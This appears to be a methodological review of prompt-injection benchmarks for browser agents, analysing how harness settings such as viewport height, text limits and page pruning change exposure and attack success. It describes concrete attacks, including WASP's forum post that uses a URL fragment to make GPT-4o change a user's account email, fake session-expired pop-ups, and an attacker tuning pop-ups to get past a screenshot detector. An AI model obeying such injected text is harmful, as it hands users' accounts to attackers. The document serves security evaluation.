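Enomoto and colleagues found that stronger models often complete more tasks from full HTML, so the developers of these models have a reason to stop shortening pages. Doing so would also expose the models to more of what strangers write into the page.

In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, the same group (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 ways of handling HTML, most of which shorten it. They first identified small sets of page elements whose removal made a successful agent fail. On WorkArena, these sets averaged about two elements. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of pages on which it kept the whole set. Coverage closely tracked task success and took 48 minutes to compute for all the methods, compared with 232 hours for full runs. A version of FocusAgent that used a large model on full HTML took 106 seconds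 per page, while simple programs took well under a second.

Coverage doesn't measure how often injections survive pruning, but a tester could measure this the same way. The tester would add an injection to each saved page, run the pruner and count how many of the shortened pages still contain it. This would give the exposure rate for a single observation without running the acting model. Exposure over a whole run could be much higher if the pruner makes a new decision at each step, because the injection then has several chances to survive. If an injection survives 2% of the time and each decision is independent, it has an 18% chance of surviving at least once in ten steps.

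A low survival rate is useful only if coverage stays high, since a pruner that deletes nearly everything also deletes most injections. Pruning does not always remove the attack. *WebSentinel* (2026) prunes pages before checking them for injections, and its detector worked slightly better on the pruned pages. Most of the injections must have survived the pruning, because the detector could not have found them otherwise.

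## Viewport presets, length limits and injection placement in benchmarks

To interpret a published attack success rate, a reader needs to know how much of each page the harness passed to the model and where on the page the tester put the injection. Papers usually describe the placement but often leave out the window size and the length limit, although many of the tests run on a few shared harnesses.

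Several of these harnesses derive from WebArena. VisualWebArena extends it with tasks that depend on images. WASP (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a prompt injection benchmark that uses VisualWebArena's copies of Reddit and GitLab, a code-sharing site. ANGLER uses VisualWebArena's harness on nine other sites. DoomArena can add its attacks to pages in BrowserGym, and RedTeamCUA builds on OSWorld, a test environment with a full desktop.

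Two other benchmarks, VPI-Bench (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) and AdaptiveVPI, use their own imitation pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaptiveVPI. "VPI" stands for visual prompt injection, an attack the agent can see on the screen.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Where the injection is | Where the run starts | Rates reported |
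|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | tree, tree with marked screenshot, or screenshot | attacker's own forum post or GitLab issue | that post or issue | diverted, completed |
| DoomArena on BrowserGym | depends on the agent | banner or pop-up | an ordinary WebArena task | completed |
| RedTeamCUA on OSWorld | depends on the agent | text any user can post, such as a forum comment | the page with the injection, except in a 50-task test | attempted, completed |
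| VPI-Bench | screenshot or HTML | pop-up, chat message or email | the imitation page | attempted, completed |
| AdaptiveVPI | screenshot, with or without a list of elements | pop-up | the page with the pop-up | diverted, engaged, completed |
| ANGLER | tree and screenshot | ordinary content, pop-up, banner or advertisement | the site's initial state; the injection can appear one to three steps later | clicked, completed |

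None of the rates in the last column is an exposure rate, though several of them set a lower limit on exposure.

### Published window sizes and limits

A short example in WebArena's README opens a window of 1,280 by 720 pixels and limits the accessibility tree to the viewport. The example is for learning the software, and the instructions for reproducing experiments are in a separate section.

VisualWebArena's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives a command for running Google's Gemini models with a text limit of 15,360 characters. According to the README, Gemini counts input in characters instead of tokens. The limit is about 3,840 tokens of English, or roughly a third of the invented 12,000-token page. A tester who copied the number for a model that counts in tokens would let through about four times as much text.

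| Source | Viewport | Text limit | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena README, example | 1,280 × 720 | only the text in the viewport | not set |
| VisualWebArena README, Gemini example | not set | 15,360 characters | 1, for a demonstration |
| WASP, paper | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| AdaptiveVPI, paper | not stated | not stated | 8 or 12, depending on the agent |
| ANGLER, paper | not stated | not stated | not stated |

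The same harness can give a model different inputs, so its name alone doesn't establish what the model received. For example, AgentLab's version of the VisualWebArena agent can supply the accessibility tree alone, the tree with a plain screenshot, or the tree with a screenshot whose elements are marked with numbers. Huang and colleagues do specify that ANGLER's screenshots were unmarked.

Commercial tools also have their own presets, which can change. AWS accepts a wide range of heights for its agent browser. Stagehand, a toolkit for building browser agents, needs a known window size because many models return click coordinates. A documentation update changed the default from 1,024 × 768 to 1,288 × 711.

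The new window is shorter than the old one, but it is also wider, so an agent may need fewer scrolls to reach a comment. If a 60-pixel comment begins 1,400 pixels down the page in the old window, the fold formula gives two scrolls for an agent that scrolls 500 pixels at a time to see all of it. In the new window, text that spans the page takes up about 80% as many lines, so the comment begins at about 1,160 pixels and the agent needs one scroll. A developer who relied on the default could therefore get a different attack success rate after an update, even with the same model and page.

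### One WASP injection, step by step

In one of WASP's tests, a user asks the agent to upvote a forum post written by the attacker. In the post, the attacker claims that the upvote function has moved and tells the reader to click a link. The link leads to the user's account settings, and its URL has a # followed by an instruction to change the account's email address. The web server ignores everything after the #.

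The test sends the agent straight to the post. GPT-4o receives the accessibility tree, a marked screenshot and the page's address. Its first action is to click the link, so the injection is in the first observation and the agent does not have to scroll. The same is likely in WASP's other forum tests, since a forum normally shows a post above its replies.

After the click, the harness gives GPT-4o the settings page and its full address as text. The model therefore receives the attacker's instruction a second time, regardless of the viewport. GPT-4o then enters the attacker's email address and saves the change.

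Evtimov and colleagues put the instruction in the URL in half of WASP's injections because VisualWebArena's harness keeps nothing from earlier steps. The other half put the whole instruction in the post or issue. On this harness, the injections in posts and issues diverted GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 22 of 84 runs, but the agents never completed the attack. They completed it in 5 of 84 runs when the instruction was in the URL. In one run without the instruction in the URL, GPT-4o went to the settings page as told, then went back to looking for the user's task. The attack failed partly because the harness had dropped the instruction by then.

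The Claude agents in WASP controlled a desktop through screenshots, kept the last ten, and had to log in and type the page's address themselves. Reaching the injection was therefore part of the test for Claude but not for GPT-4o. Evtimov and colleagues inspected Claude's runs and found that it tended to forget the starting address and explored other parts of the site until it ran out of actions. They do not report how many attack runs ended this way.

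Injections that put the instruction in a URL diverted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 85.7% of runs, so it must have seen the injection in at least that share and missed it in at most 14.3%. When the whole instruction was in the text of the post or issue, the rate was 31.0%. Both kinds of injection appeared in the same place, so Claude probably saw them about equally often, and most of the difference probably comes from how it responded to the wording.

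Claude may have missed the second half of the instruction in the address attack, because a screenshot shows only the part of an address that fits in the address bar. In the upvote test, the harmful part ends about 155 characters into the address. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude could not always see such instructions in full. When an instruction in the address diverted the two Claude models, they completed the attack in 2 of 70 cases, compared with 6 of 24 when the whole instruction was in the text. However, OpenAI's o1, which worked from text instead of screenshots, shows a similar pattern in its more vulnerable configuration (4 of 41 and 10 of 31), so a cut-off address is probably not the whole explanation.

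WASP's attacker can write only what an ordinary user can, and cannot create pop-ups or change the page's layout. The injection need not be far down the page, though, because the user's request is about the attacker's own post. If the attacker instead commented on someone else's long thread, the comment might be several scrolls below the fold. That attack would need no extra permissions, but its exposure rate could be far lower.

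### Attacks placed in view

VPI-Bench puts its injections where the agent is almost certain to look. About 77% of its 306 test cases put the injection in pop-up advertisements on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, which Cao and colleagues built from screenshots of the real sites. The rest deliver it as a chat message or an email. The agent is most likely to see the pop-ups, since it may have to open an email or scroll through a long one.

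AdaptiveVPI uses only pop-ups, each placed over a screenshot of one of ten websites. It tests two types of agent, both using the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One receives only a screenshot and answers with coordinates, while the other also receives a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and input fields. With no defense, the screenshot-only agent went on to the attacker's page in 93.3% of the runs that had one, and the other agent did so in all of them. The screenshot-only agent was therefore exposed to the pop-up in at least 93.3% of those runs, and the other agent in all of them.

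The pop-ups look routine. One, for example, displays a message that the agent's session has expired, with a request to sign in again. The address behind the button is in the page's HTML, which neither agent receives in full. The run counts as exposed because the agent has received the attacker's request, even though it cannot check where the button leads. The agents completed the attack in about nine runs out of ten, which shows how readily they click such a pop-up, but not that they would visit a suspicious address they could see.

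Zhang and colleagues also retested VPI-Bench's pop-ups, whose text openly states the harmful task. They gave the screenshot-only agent one screenshot of each of 234 pages and scored only its first click. In 71.8% of cases, the agent clicked inside the pop-up somewhere other than its close button. As in *MIRAGE*, scrolling could not affect the rate.

The other agent finished three runs on each of 57 of VPI-Bench's pop-up cases. It tried to follow the injection in 98.8% of runs and completed the attack in 35.1%. It completed the attack in 59 of 63 runs when the task was only to upload a file, but in just 1 of 108 when it also had to delete or edit one. The agent saw the injection in nearly every run of both groups, so the low rate in the second group reflects the difficulty of the attacker's task.

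The framing of a screenshot can also affect a defense. SnapGuard, which looks for injections in screenshots, lowered the success of AdaptiveVPI's standard attacks on the agent with the element list from 89.3% to 15.9%. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, and Zhang and colleagues found that plain borders in this agent's screenshots pushed most pages below that check's threshold. The reduction therefore depended partly on how the harness rendered the page, and might have been different without the borders. After an automated attacker adjusted the pop-ups' wording and background, success rose to 80.6%.

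### Comparing rates from the two designs

Suppose a model follows 40% of the injections it receives. Its attack success rate is 40% in a pop-up test where every run is exposed, and 14% in a test with comments far down the page, where 35% of runs are exposed. If the pop-up test counts a click as success while the comment test requires a completed attack, and the model completes half the attacks it starts, the same model's rate in the comment test drops to 7%.

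Published rates for one model can differ even more. WASP reports that GPT-4o completed 3.6% of attacks when it received the tree and a marked screenshot, while RedTeamCUA reports a rate of 66.2%. Exposure probably explains little of this gap, because both tests start the agent where the injection is. RedTeamCUA counts an attack as successful if any of three runs succeeds, but applying that rule to WASP would raise its 3.6% only to about 10%. The tests also differ in what the harness retains and in the attacker's goals. Dividing each rate by its exposure rate would not remove these differences.

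How useful a defense appears can depend on which design is used. In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues added a warning about hijacking to GPT-4o's prompt, and the injection then diverted the agent in 22.6% of runs, down from 42.9%. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same warning to their screenshot-only agent, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 92.0% to 97.2%. The models differ, so placement alone may not explain the different results. But the warning tells the agent to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a notice that a session has expired does not obviously conflict with that request.

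The attackers also need different kinds of access. An attacker needs an advertising slot or some control over the page to show a pop-up, but only a user account in WASP. A high success rate for pop-up advertisements is of little relevance to a forum that carries no advertising, even if the rate is accurate. To compare the effect of placement, a tester would have to put the same text in a pop-up and in a comment, score both the same way and log whether the agent was exposed to the text in each run.

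### What AdvSim2Real's marker measures

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that looks like an exposure rate, which is unusual. The paper describes a way to train a web agent against an attacker that learns at the same time. Both work in a simulated web, where a language model called a world model predicts the next page as an accessibility tree after each action. The attacker can request one injection per run by specifying an instruction and a marker. The marker is text that should appear on the page if the injection arrives. The world model then generates a page that includes the injection in some form.

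In the tests, three versions of the trained attacker requested an injection in 66.5% to 81.0% of runs, but the exact marker text was visible in 0.22% to 0.48% of runs. This second range appears to understate how often the agent was exposed to injections. Before training, the agent completed 74.9% of its tasks without attacks and 48.1% with them. Injections that reached fewer than one run in 200 could account for at most half a percentage point of that drop.

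The marker is rare because the world model rewrites the attacker's request. It renders a plausible request in the style of the page, and softens or drops an implausible one. A notice can therefore carry the attacker's instruction without the attacker's exact words. Hashmi and colleagues use the marker to check delivery, but a run can count as attacked without it. During training they used a looser check, which also accepted a page containing at least 60% of the marker's longer words.

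The marker rate is thus a lower limit on how often the requested text arrived, and the request rate is an upper limit. For the trained attackers, the range runs from under 0.5% to as much as 81%, which is too wide to determine how often the agent ignored an injection it received. The range is much narrower for Kimi-K3, a frontier model that was not part of the training. It requested an injection in 95.0% to 98.0% of runs, and its marker appeared in 72.3% to 80.9%.

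The fall in completed tasks shows that the requests had some effect, but not that the agent read and obeyed an instruction. In 29.1% of matched pairs of runs with the trained attackers, the agent succeeded without an attack and failed with one, while in 5.5% the reverse happened. Some failures may have occurred because the world model removed a button the task needed when it added the injection. Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether each task was still possible after an injection or measure whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

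Including runs in which the attacker requested nothing also understates the damage. Across all runs, the fully trained agent's task completion rate was 23.9 percentage points lower under attack than without one. The gap was 31.9 points when only attacked runs with a request were counted. The second comparison is less reliable because the attacker chose when to make a request and may have done so more often on harder tasks.

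These results are relevant to how a tester should log exposure because, as with summaries, a search for the attacker's exact words can miss nearly every injection when a model rewrites the page. They don't apply to scrolling, since the simulated pages are text and have no viewport.

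## Whether harness settings change attack success independently of the model

If a taller viewport or a looser length limit raises a reported attack success rate, the rise may come entirely from the harness. The argument for this has three steps:

1. With the model fixed, changing a harness setting changes the exposure rate.
2. The change does not affect the attack success rate given exposure.
3. The reported attack success rate can therefore change because of the harness alone.

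A harness setting can change the attack success rate while the model stays the same. Leaving aside agents that perform the harmful action unprompted, the attack success rate is e × r, where e is the exposure rate and r is the success rate given exposure. If a taller window raises e from 36% to 100%, the attack success rate changes unless r falls by just enough to offset the increase, for example from 30% to 10.8%. The other exception is a model that never follows injections, which scores zero at any exposure rate.

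Correcting a score for low exposure depends on step 2. In the short window, dividing the reported rate of 10.8% by the exposure rate of 36% gives r = 30%. A tester who uses that 30% to predict the score in a tall window assumes that r is the same there. If a larger screenshot makes the comment easier to overlook and r drops to 20%, the prediction is 10 points too high.

Step 2 can fail even if the model responds to every comment as before. Suppose half the runs have a comment near the top of the page, which the model follows 40% of the time when it sees it, and half have one further down, which it follows 20% of the time when it sees it. A short window that shows only the upper comments gives e = 50% and r = 40%. A tall window that shows all the comments gives e = 100% and r = 30%. r falls because the tall window adds runs in which the model is less likely to comply.

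### Two starting points in RedTeamCUA

The closest published test of step 1 comes from Liao and colleagues, who ran the same 50 attacks from two starting points. In the decoupled test, the agent starts on the page with the injection, and in the end-to-end test it has to find that page. Both tests used a 1080p screen resolution, so the starting page varied but the viewport did not.

Attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 100% of the decoupled tests and 50% of the end-to-end ones. The rates were 94% and 42% for Operator without checks, a variant that proceeds as if an inattentive user had approved every request for permission. For both agents, the end-to-end rate was about half the decoupled rate, but the starting page is not the only reason for the difference.

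Liao and colleagues chose these 50 tasks because attacks on them had succeeded most often in the decoupled tests. Across the whole benchmark, the same two agents had decoupled attack success rates of 42.9% and 30.9%. The rates near 100% are partly a result of this selection, and repeating the chosen tasks from the same page would probably give lower rates.

The two columns also seem to count success differently. By default, an attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs, and the decoupled figures probably follow this rule. The end-to-end figures probably reflect a single run, because the paper does not repeat the rule for that test and its breakdown of those results gives one outcome per task.

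Other results in the paper allow a rough adjustment. Over the whole benchmark, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least once in 42.9% of cases, at least twice in 32.5% and all three times in 21.6%. The average of these three numbers, 32.3%, is the success rate of a single run. An attack that worked at least once thus worked in about 75% of its runs. For Operator without checks the same calculation gives 57%. Applying these ratios to the 50 tasks gives the middle column:

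| Agent | Decoupled, any of three runs | Decoupled, one run (estimate) | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Operator without checks | 94% | 54% | 42% |

The true single-run rates may be higher, since the chosen tasks were unusually easy to attack. Even so, half or more of the published drop could come from the counting rule. The end-to-end runs also allowed 50 steps instead of 10, which gives an agent more time to complete an attack, and used a different wording of the user's request.

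Liao and colleagues attribute the drop largely to limited capability, such as failing to find the page. This is plausible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed to find the page in 15 of its 50 end-to-end runs. Operator, with its checks on, missed the page in only 4 of 50. If the checks do not affect navigation, missed pages would lower the 94% only to about 86%, so most of Operator's drop must have another cause.

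The 15 missed pages still support step 1, because the decoupled test exposes the same model in every run. But a setting such as a turn limit changes exposure only if agents reach it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, limits of three, five and seven turns produced almost identical attack success rates, because most agents finished their tasks within three tool calls.

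### Excluding runs that never reached the page

Liao and colleagues sorted the end-to-end runs by outcome, which makes it possible to recalculate the rates without the navigation failures.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Never reached the page | Rate over all 50 runs | Rate over runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 15 | 50% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
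| Operator, with checks | 5 | 4 | 10% | 11% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks safer than Sonnet 4.5 across all runs, but more vulnerable across only the runs in which the agent found the page. The published outcomes for Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47 instead of 50, but this does not change the order. Its attack success rate is 64% with 47 as the denominator, and 66% if all three missing runs are counted as successful attacks.

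The reversal is a good illustration but weak evidence about these two models, because with so few runs either difference could be due to chance. The choice of tasks also biases the comparison against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its failures helped determine which 50 attacks to keep, whereas Sonnet 4.5 was not in that round of tests.

In the navigation counts, moving from the decoupled test to the end-to-end test lowered exposure by 30 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not change it for Sonnet 4.5. Exposure therefore depends on the combination of model and setting, so a tester cannot measure it with one model and apply the result to every model in the same harness. The effect of viewport height should also depend on the model. An agent that reads every page to the end will see a comment 1,500 pixels down the page in any window, while one that stops at the first plausible answer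 will see it only in a tall window. Lia and Dipta's benchmark BACKDROP showed the same dependence on a larger scale, with stronger models receiving more of the planted text.

### Whether the response stays the same

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the page containing the injection by itself, attacks succeeded 71% of the time, close to the 75% estimated for a single run starting on that page. Comparing the 71% with the published 100% would wrongly suggest that finding the page first makes the agent much more cautious. *Silent Egress* reports that injected instructions worked in 100% of runs when placed in a page's body, title or link, and in 96.7% when placed in its metadata. But the model was small and followed nearly every injected instruction, so any effect of position would have been hard to detect.

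Attack success can fall even when exposure to the injection does not. When Liao and colleagues repeated their decoupled tests with the accessibility tree added to the screenshot, attack success fell for every agent except Operator with its checks on. Adding the tree cannot have reduced exposure, because the agents still received the screenshot.

| Agent | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|
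| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Operator without checks | 30.9% | 20.7% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 8.5% |

Liao and colleagues suggest that the text helps agents recognize an injection. The tree may also have made some agents less capable, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 84% of its ordinary tasks with it and 96% without. Lower capability is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o, because its completion rate hardly changed while the share of attacks it attempted fell from 92.5% to 79.2%. Exposure was 100% in both settings, so correcting these scores for exposure would not remove the difference.

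Changing the harness can have a larger effect. Cao and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's computer-use harness and in the open-source harness Browser Use. On the imitation Amazon site, where the injection was a pop-up, attacks succeeded in 31.7% of computer-use runs and 100% of Browser Use runs. In the chat application, they succeeded in 46.2% of computer-use runs and 16.7% of Browser Use runs. Each harness had its own test cases, and Anthropic's includes an extra layer of defense, so the rates are not directly comparable. But the Amazon result is unlikely to be due to agents not seeing the injection, since a pop-up is hard to miss in either harness.

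Benchmarks for other kinds of agents report similar effects. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness altered one model's attack success rate more than fourfold. The safest model also changed, from GLM-5.2 on one harness to MiniMax M3 on two others. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two harnesses. On OpenClaw, injections in skill files, which contain instructions for particular kinds of work, succeeded more often than those in emails (55% vs. 45%). On Nanobot, email injections succeeded more often (62.5% vs. 50%). These overall rates combine exposure and response, so they support the conclusion in step 3 but don't settle step 2.

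*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested harmful requests sent directly to the agent, so the agent always saw the attack. PAIR, a program that revises its request after each failure, succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the same model ran inside an agent harness. These were user requests rather than injections, and the model did not receive identical text because PAIR adapts its wording to each system. The difference is still large enough to make it hard to argue that a model has one fixed rate of compliance.

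A harness can also affect attack success by triggering a defense. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, plain borders around screenshots set off an alarm.

The model also affects attack success. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks on the same harness, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

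### Injections that arrive later

A short window or a paged accessibility tree can delay an agent's exposure to an injection without removing it. If the attacker's text is in a comment three scrolls down, the agent has already taken several steps toward the user's goal before reading it. Step 2 holds only if this delay makes no difference.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (May 2026) placed the same kind of payload in the result of an agent's first, second or third tool call, with 20 runs for each position. The agent used GPT-4o-mini and worked with text, so the tests did not involve a viewport.

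| Tool call with the injection | Exposed runs | Followed it, exposed runs | Followed it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |

Between the first call and the third, exposure falls by a factor of 2.6 and the rate given exposure by a factor of 2.3, so the two contribute about equally to the decline. The paper attributes the decline almost entirely to falling exposure, which is right only for the step from the first call to the second. If only exposure had changed in that step, the overall rate would have been 23%, close to the observed 20%. Exposure is the same at the second and third calls, so the further drop to 10% comes entirely from the lower rate given exposure.

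The decline in the response, from 12 of 18 exposed runs at the earlier positions to 2 of 7 at the later ones, is uncertain. If position had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The decline may also reflect the kind of task instead of the timing, since only longer tasks reach a third tool call.

Cao and colleagues compared early and late injections in email and chat, using two Claude models that work from screenshots. Early injections appeared in the agent's first screenshot, and late ones appeared afterward, for example in the last email of the inbox. Attack success remained high in both conditions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones. This suggests that delay has no large general effect, and that a single correction for it would be hard to apply to every model. Some of the difference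 between early and late injections may also come from emails the agent never opened.

### A second reversal, in transcripts

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a standard for claims about why agents fail. As a cautionary example, it reanalyzes 15,960 attack runs from ActBench, a collection of agent transcripts. The reanalysis compares injections in the responses of online services with injections in local sources, such as files and stored memories, rather than comparing models.

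| Place of the injection | Unsafe, all runs | Exposure found in the transcript | Unsafe, where exposure was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service response | 57.9% | 96.65% | 58.47% |
| Local source | 56.5% | 69.31% | 65.81% |

Service responses appear slightly more dangerous than local sources across all runs, but local sources appear more dangerous when only runs with known exposure are counted. This resembles the reversal between the two Claude models, but the exposure figures here mean something different. They give the share of runs in which a program found all or part of the injected text in the transcript, and a run without a match may still have been exposed.

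Many of the runs with no match probably did receive the injection. Of the 755 unmatched local runs, 267 (35.4%) ended in an unsafe action, as did 40.0% of the 452 unmatched service runs. Agents that never received the injection would seldom have done what the attacker wanted, unless the benchmark's definition of an unsafe action is very loose. The matching was more lenient for service responses, where unchanged harmless text in the same field could count as a match.

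Which source has the higher rate given exposure depends on what happened in the unmatched runs. If all of them were exposed, the rates given exposure equal the overall rates, and service responses stay slightly ahead. If only the unmatched runs that ended in an unsafe action were exposed, the rates are 59.0% for services and 70.4% for local sources. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had required a match in at least 70% of runs of each kind. Because the local runs fell 17 short, they declared that the comparison could not be evaluated, so the second reversal is not reliable.

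### Which rate to report

A company that deploys a browser agent needs to know how often attacks will succeed against its users. An attack that the agent never sees does no harm, so the company has good reason to count all runs from the start of the task. End-to-end tests also reveal risks that grow with capability. In RedTeamCUA, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 83% of the time on the 50 chosen tasks, so the agent must have reached the injection at least that often. An end-to-end estimate applies only to the tested harness and similar pages, so the company has to measure again if an update makes the window taller.

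To decide whether training has made a model more resistant, its developer instead needs runs in which the model was exposed to the injection. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measures compliance in such runs. It counts an agent as complying if, after exposure, the agent makes a call that changes something and contains the attacker's email address, web address or bank account. Most of its analyses exclude runs that use up their token budget without acting and report their number separately, whereas a benchmark would normally record them as failed attacks. Measuring the rate over exposed runs also helps developers find dangers that a low exposure rate would hide, such as a model that would obey nearly every comment if the harness showed it more of the page.

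This rate is more accurately described as how often the model complies with particular attacks in a particular harness than as a property of the model. In the large public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, although every attempt reached the model. The gap between 0.5% and 83% reflects differences in attacks, tasks and scoring rules as well as in harnesses.

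Publishing both exposure and compliance rates helps locate the cause of a result. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, no attack on Claude Haiku succeeded. With the injection in the first tool result, the agent called no tools in 9 of 20 runs, so it was never exposed, and in the other 11 it was exposed but did not comply. The paper warns that Haiku's attack success rate would rise toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use tools every time. The breakdown does not support this, because even if Haiku had followed the injection in all nine unexposed runs, its rate would have been 45%.

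Reporting both rates does not settle what counts as success. Ying and colleagues scored the same runs by two methods, which agreed closely on full successes (5.6% and 5.3%) but not on partial ones (2.0% and 7.3%). A complete report would give the scoring rule and, for each group, the number of runs, the number exposed and the number of successes, so that readers could calculate either rate.

### Where attackers can write

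One possible objection is that exposure is a minor concern because attackers will put their text where agents are sure to see it. Cao and colleagues argue similarly that an attacker who places instructions in visible locations on a large scale, in pop-ups, social media, messages and emails, will probably reach some agents. If real injections are always in view, a test with guaranteed exposure is also the most realistic one.

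This fairly describes an attacker who runs a website or buys advertising, but many attackers have less choice. Liao and colleagues criticize tests in which the attacker controls the whole page. Their attacker can write only where ordinary users can. A commenter can reply early or pick short threads, which makes the agent more likely to see the comment but doesn't guarantee it.

Exposure also matters when an attacker works at scale. If an attacker's comments receive 10,000 visits from agents that follow 20% of the injections they see, an exposure rate of 100% produces 2,000 victims and a rate of 10% produces 200. The attacker succeeds in both cases, but the harness settings determine how many users are harmed. Cao and colleagues expect injections in practice to appear later in a run, after the agent has visited several pages.

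Attackers may want to hide their text from people, which can also hide it from agents that read screenshots. In a survey of injections on the web, Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 with low contrast between text and background and 1,358 in extremely small type. Some of the low-contrast text may be pale but still visible, since the survey's threshold was a contrast ratio of 4.5. White text on a white page, however, would be missing from a screenshot and present in the accessibility tree.

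### A crossed experiment

A direct test of the argument would vary viewport height, length limit, placement and model in every combination.

In this example, a forum page is 12,000 tokens long, and the harness gives the model a screenshot and the accessibility tree of the whole page, cut at a fixed length. The tester puts the same comment either at the top of the page or 1,500 pixels down, which is 6,000 tokens into the tree. The table shows where the lower comment appears before the agent scrolls.

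| Viewport height | Room for the tree (tokens) | In the first screenshot | In the first tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 5,000 | no | no |
| 720 | 40,000 | no | yes |
| 2,048 | 5,000 | yes | no |
| 2,048 | 40,000 | yes | yes |

Exposure depends on scrolling in the first row only. A tester who changed the viewport height while leaving 40,000 tokens for the tree would find no effect on exposure and might conclude that height never matters. This is the main reason to test combinations of settings instead of changing them one at a time.

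The comment at the top always reaches the model, so it tests step 2. For the lower comment, the logged exposure rate tests step 1 and the attack success rate tests step 3. If step 2 holds, the lower comment's attack success rate divided by its exposure rate should be the same in every row.

The models should differ in how thoroughly they explore, because the effect of the harness settings on exposure depends on that. Four models, two heights, two limits and two placements make 32 combinations. Running each of 50 tasks twice gives 100 runs per combination, or 3,200 in total. The margin of error on each combination's attack success rate is at most about 10 percentage points. The margin is wider for success rates calculated only from exposed runs when there are few of them, so the tester should add decoupled runs that begin with the lower comment already on screen. Runs without the comment would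 show how often agents take the harmful action unprompted.

The tester has to hold everything else constant, including the step limit, the number of past observations the harness keeps and the user's request. In VPI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of runs when the user wanted replies to emails and in 16.7% when the user wanted summaries. Each run should also count once, since scoring the best of three tries would inflate the success rate for some combinations more than others.

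Agents take different routes to the same page, which adds noise and changes the mix of runs exposed to the injection. To reduce this, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend pausing a run just before the agent opens the page, saving the complete state, and continuing from copies that differ only in the setting under study. They also found that saved states can be misleading. In one test environment with random tool failures, copies of each of 24 saved states agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 cases at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one. The copies had not preserved the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Testers should therefore compare some copies with the uninterrupted run. They should also continue from each state several times, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently.
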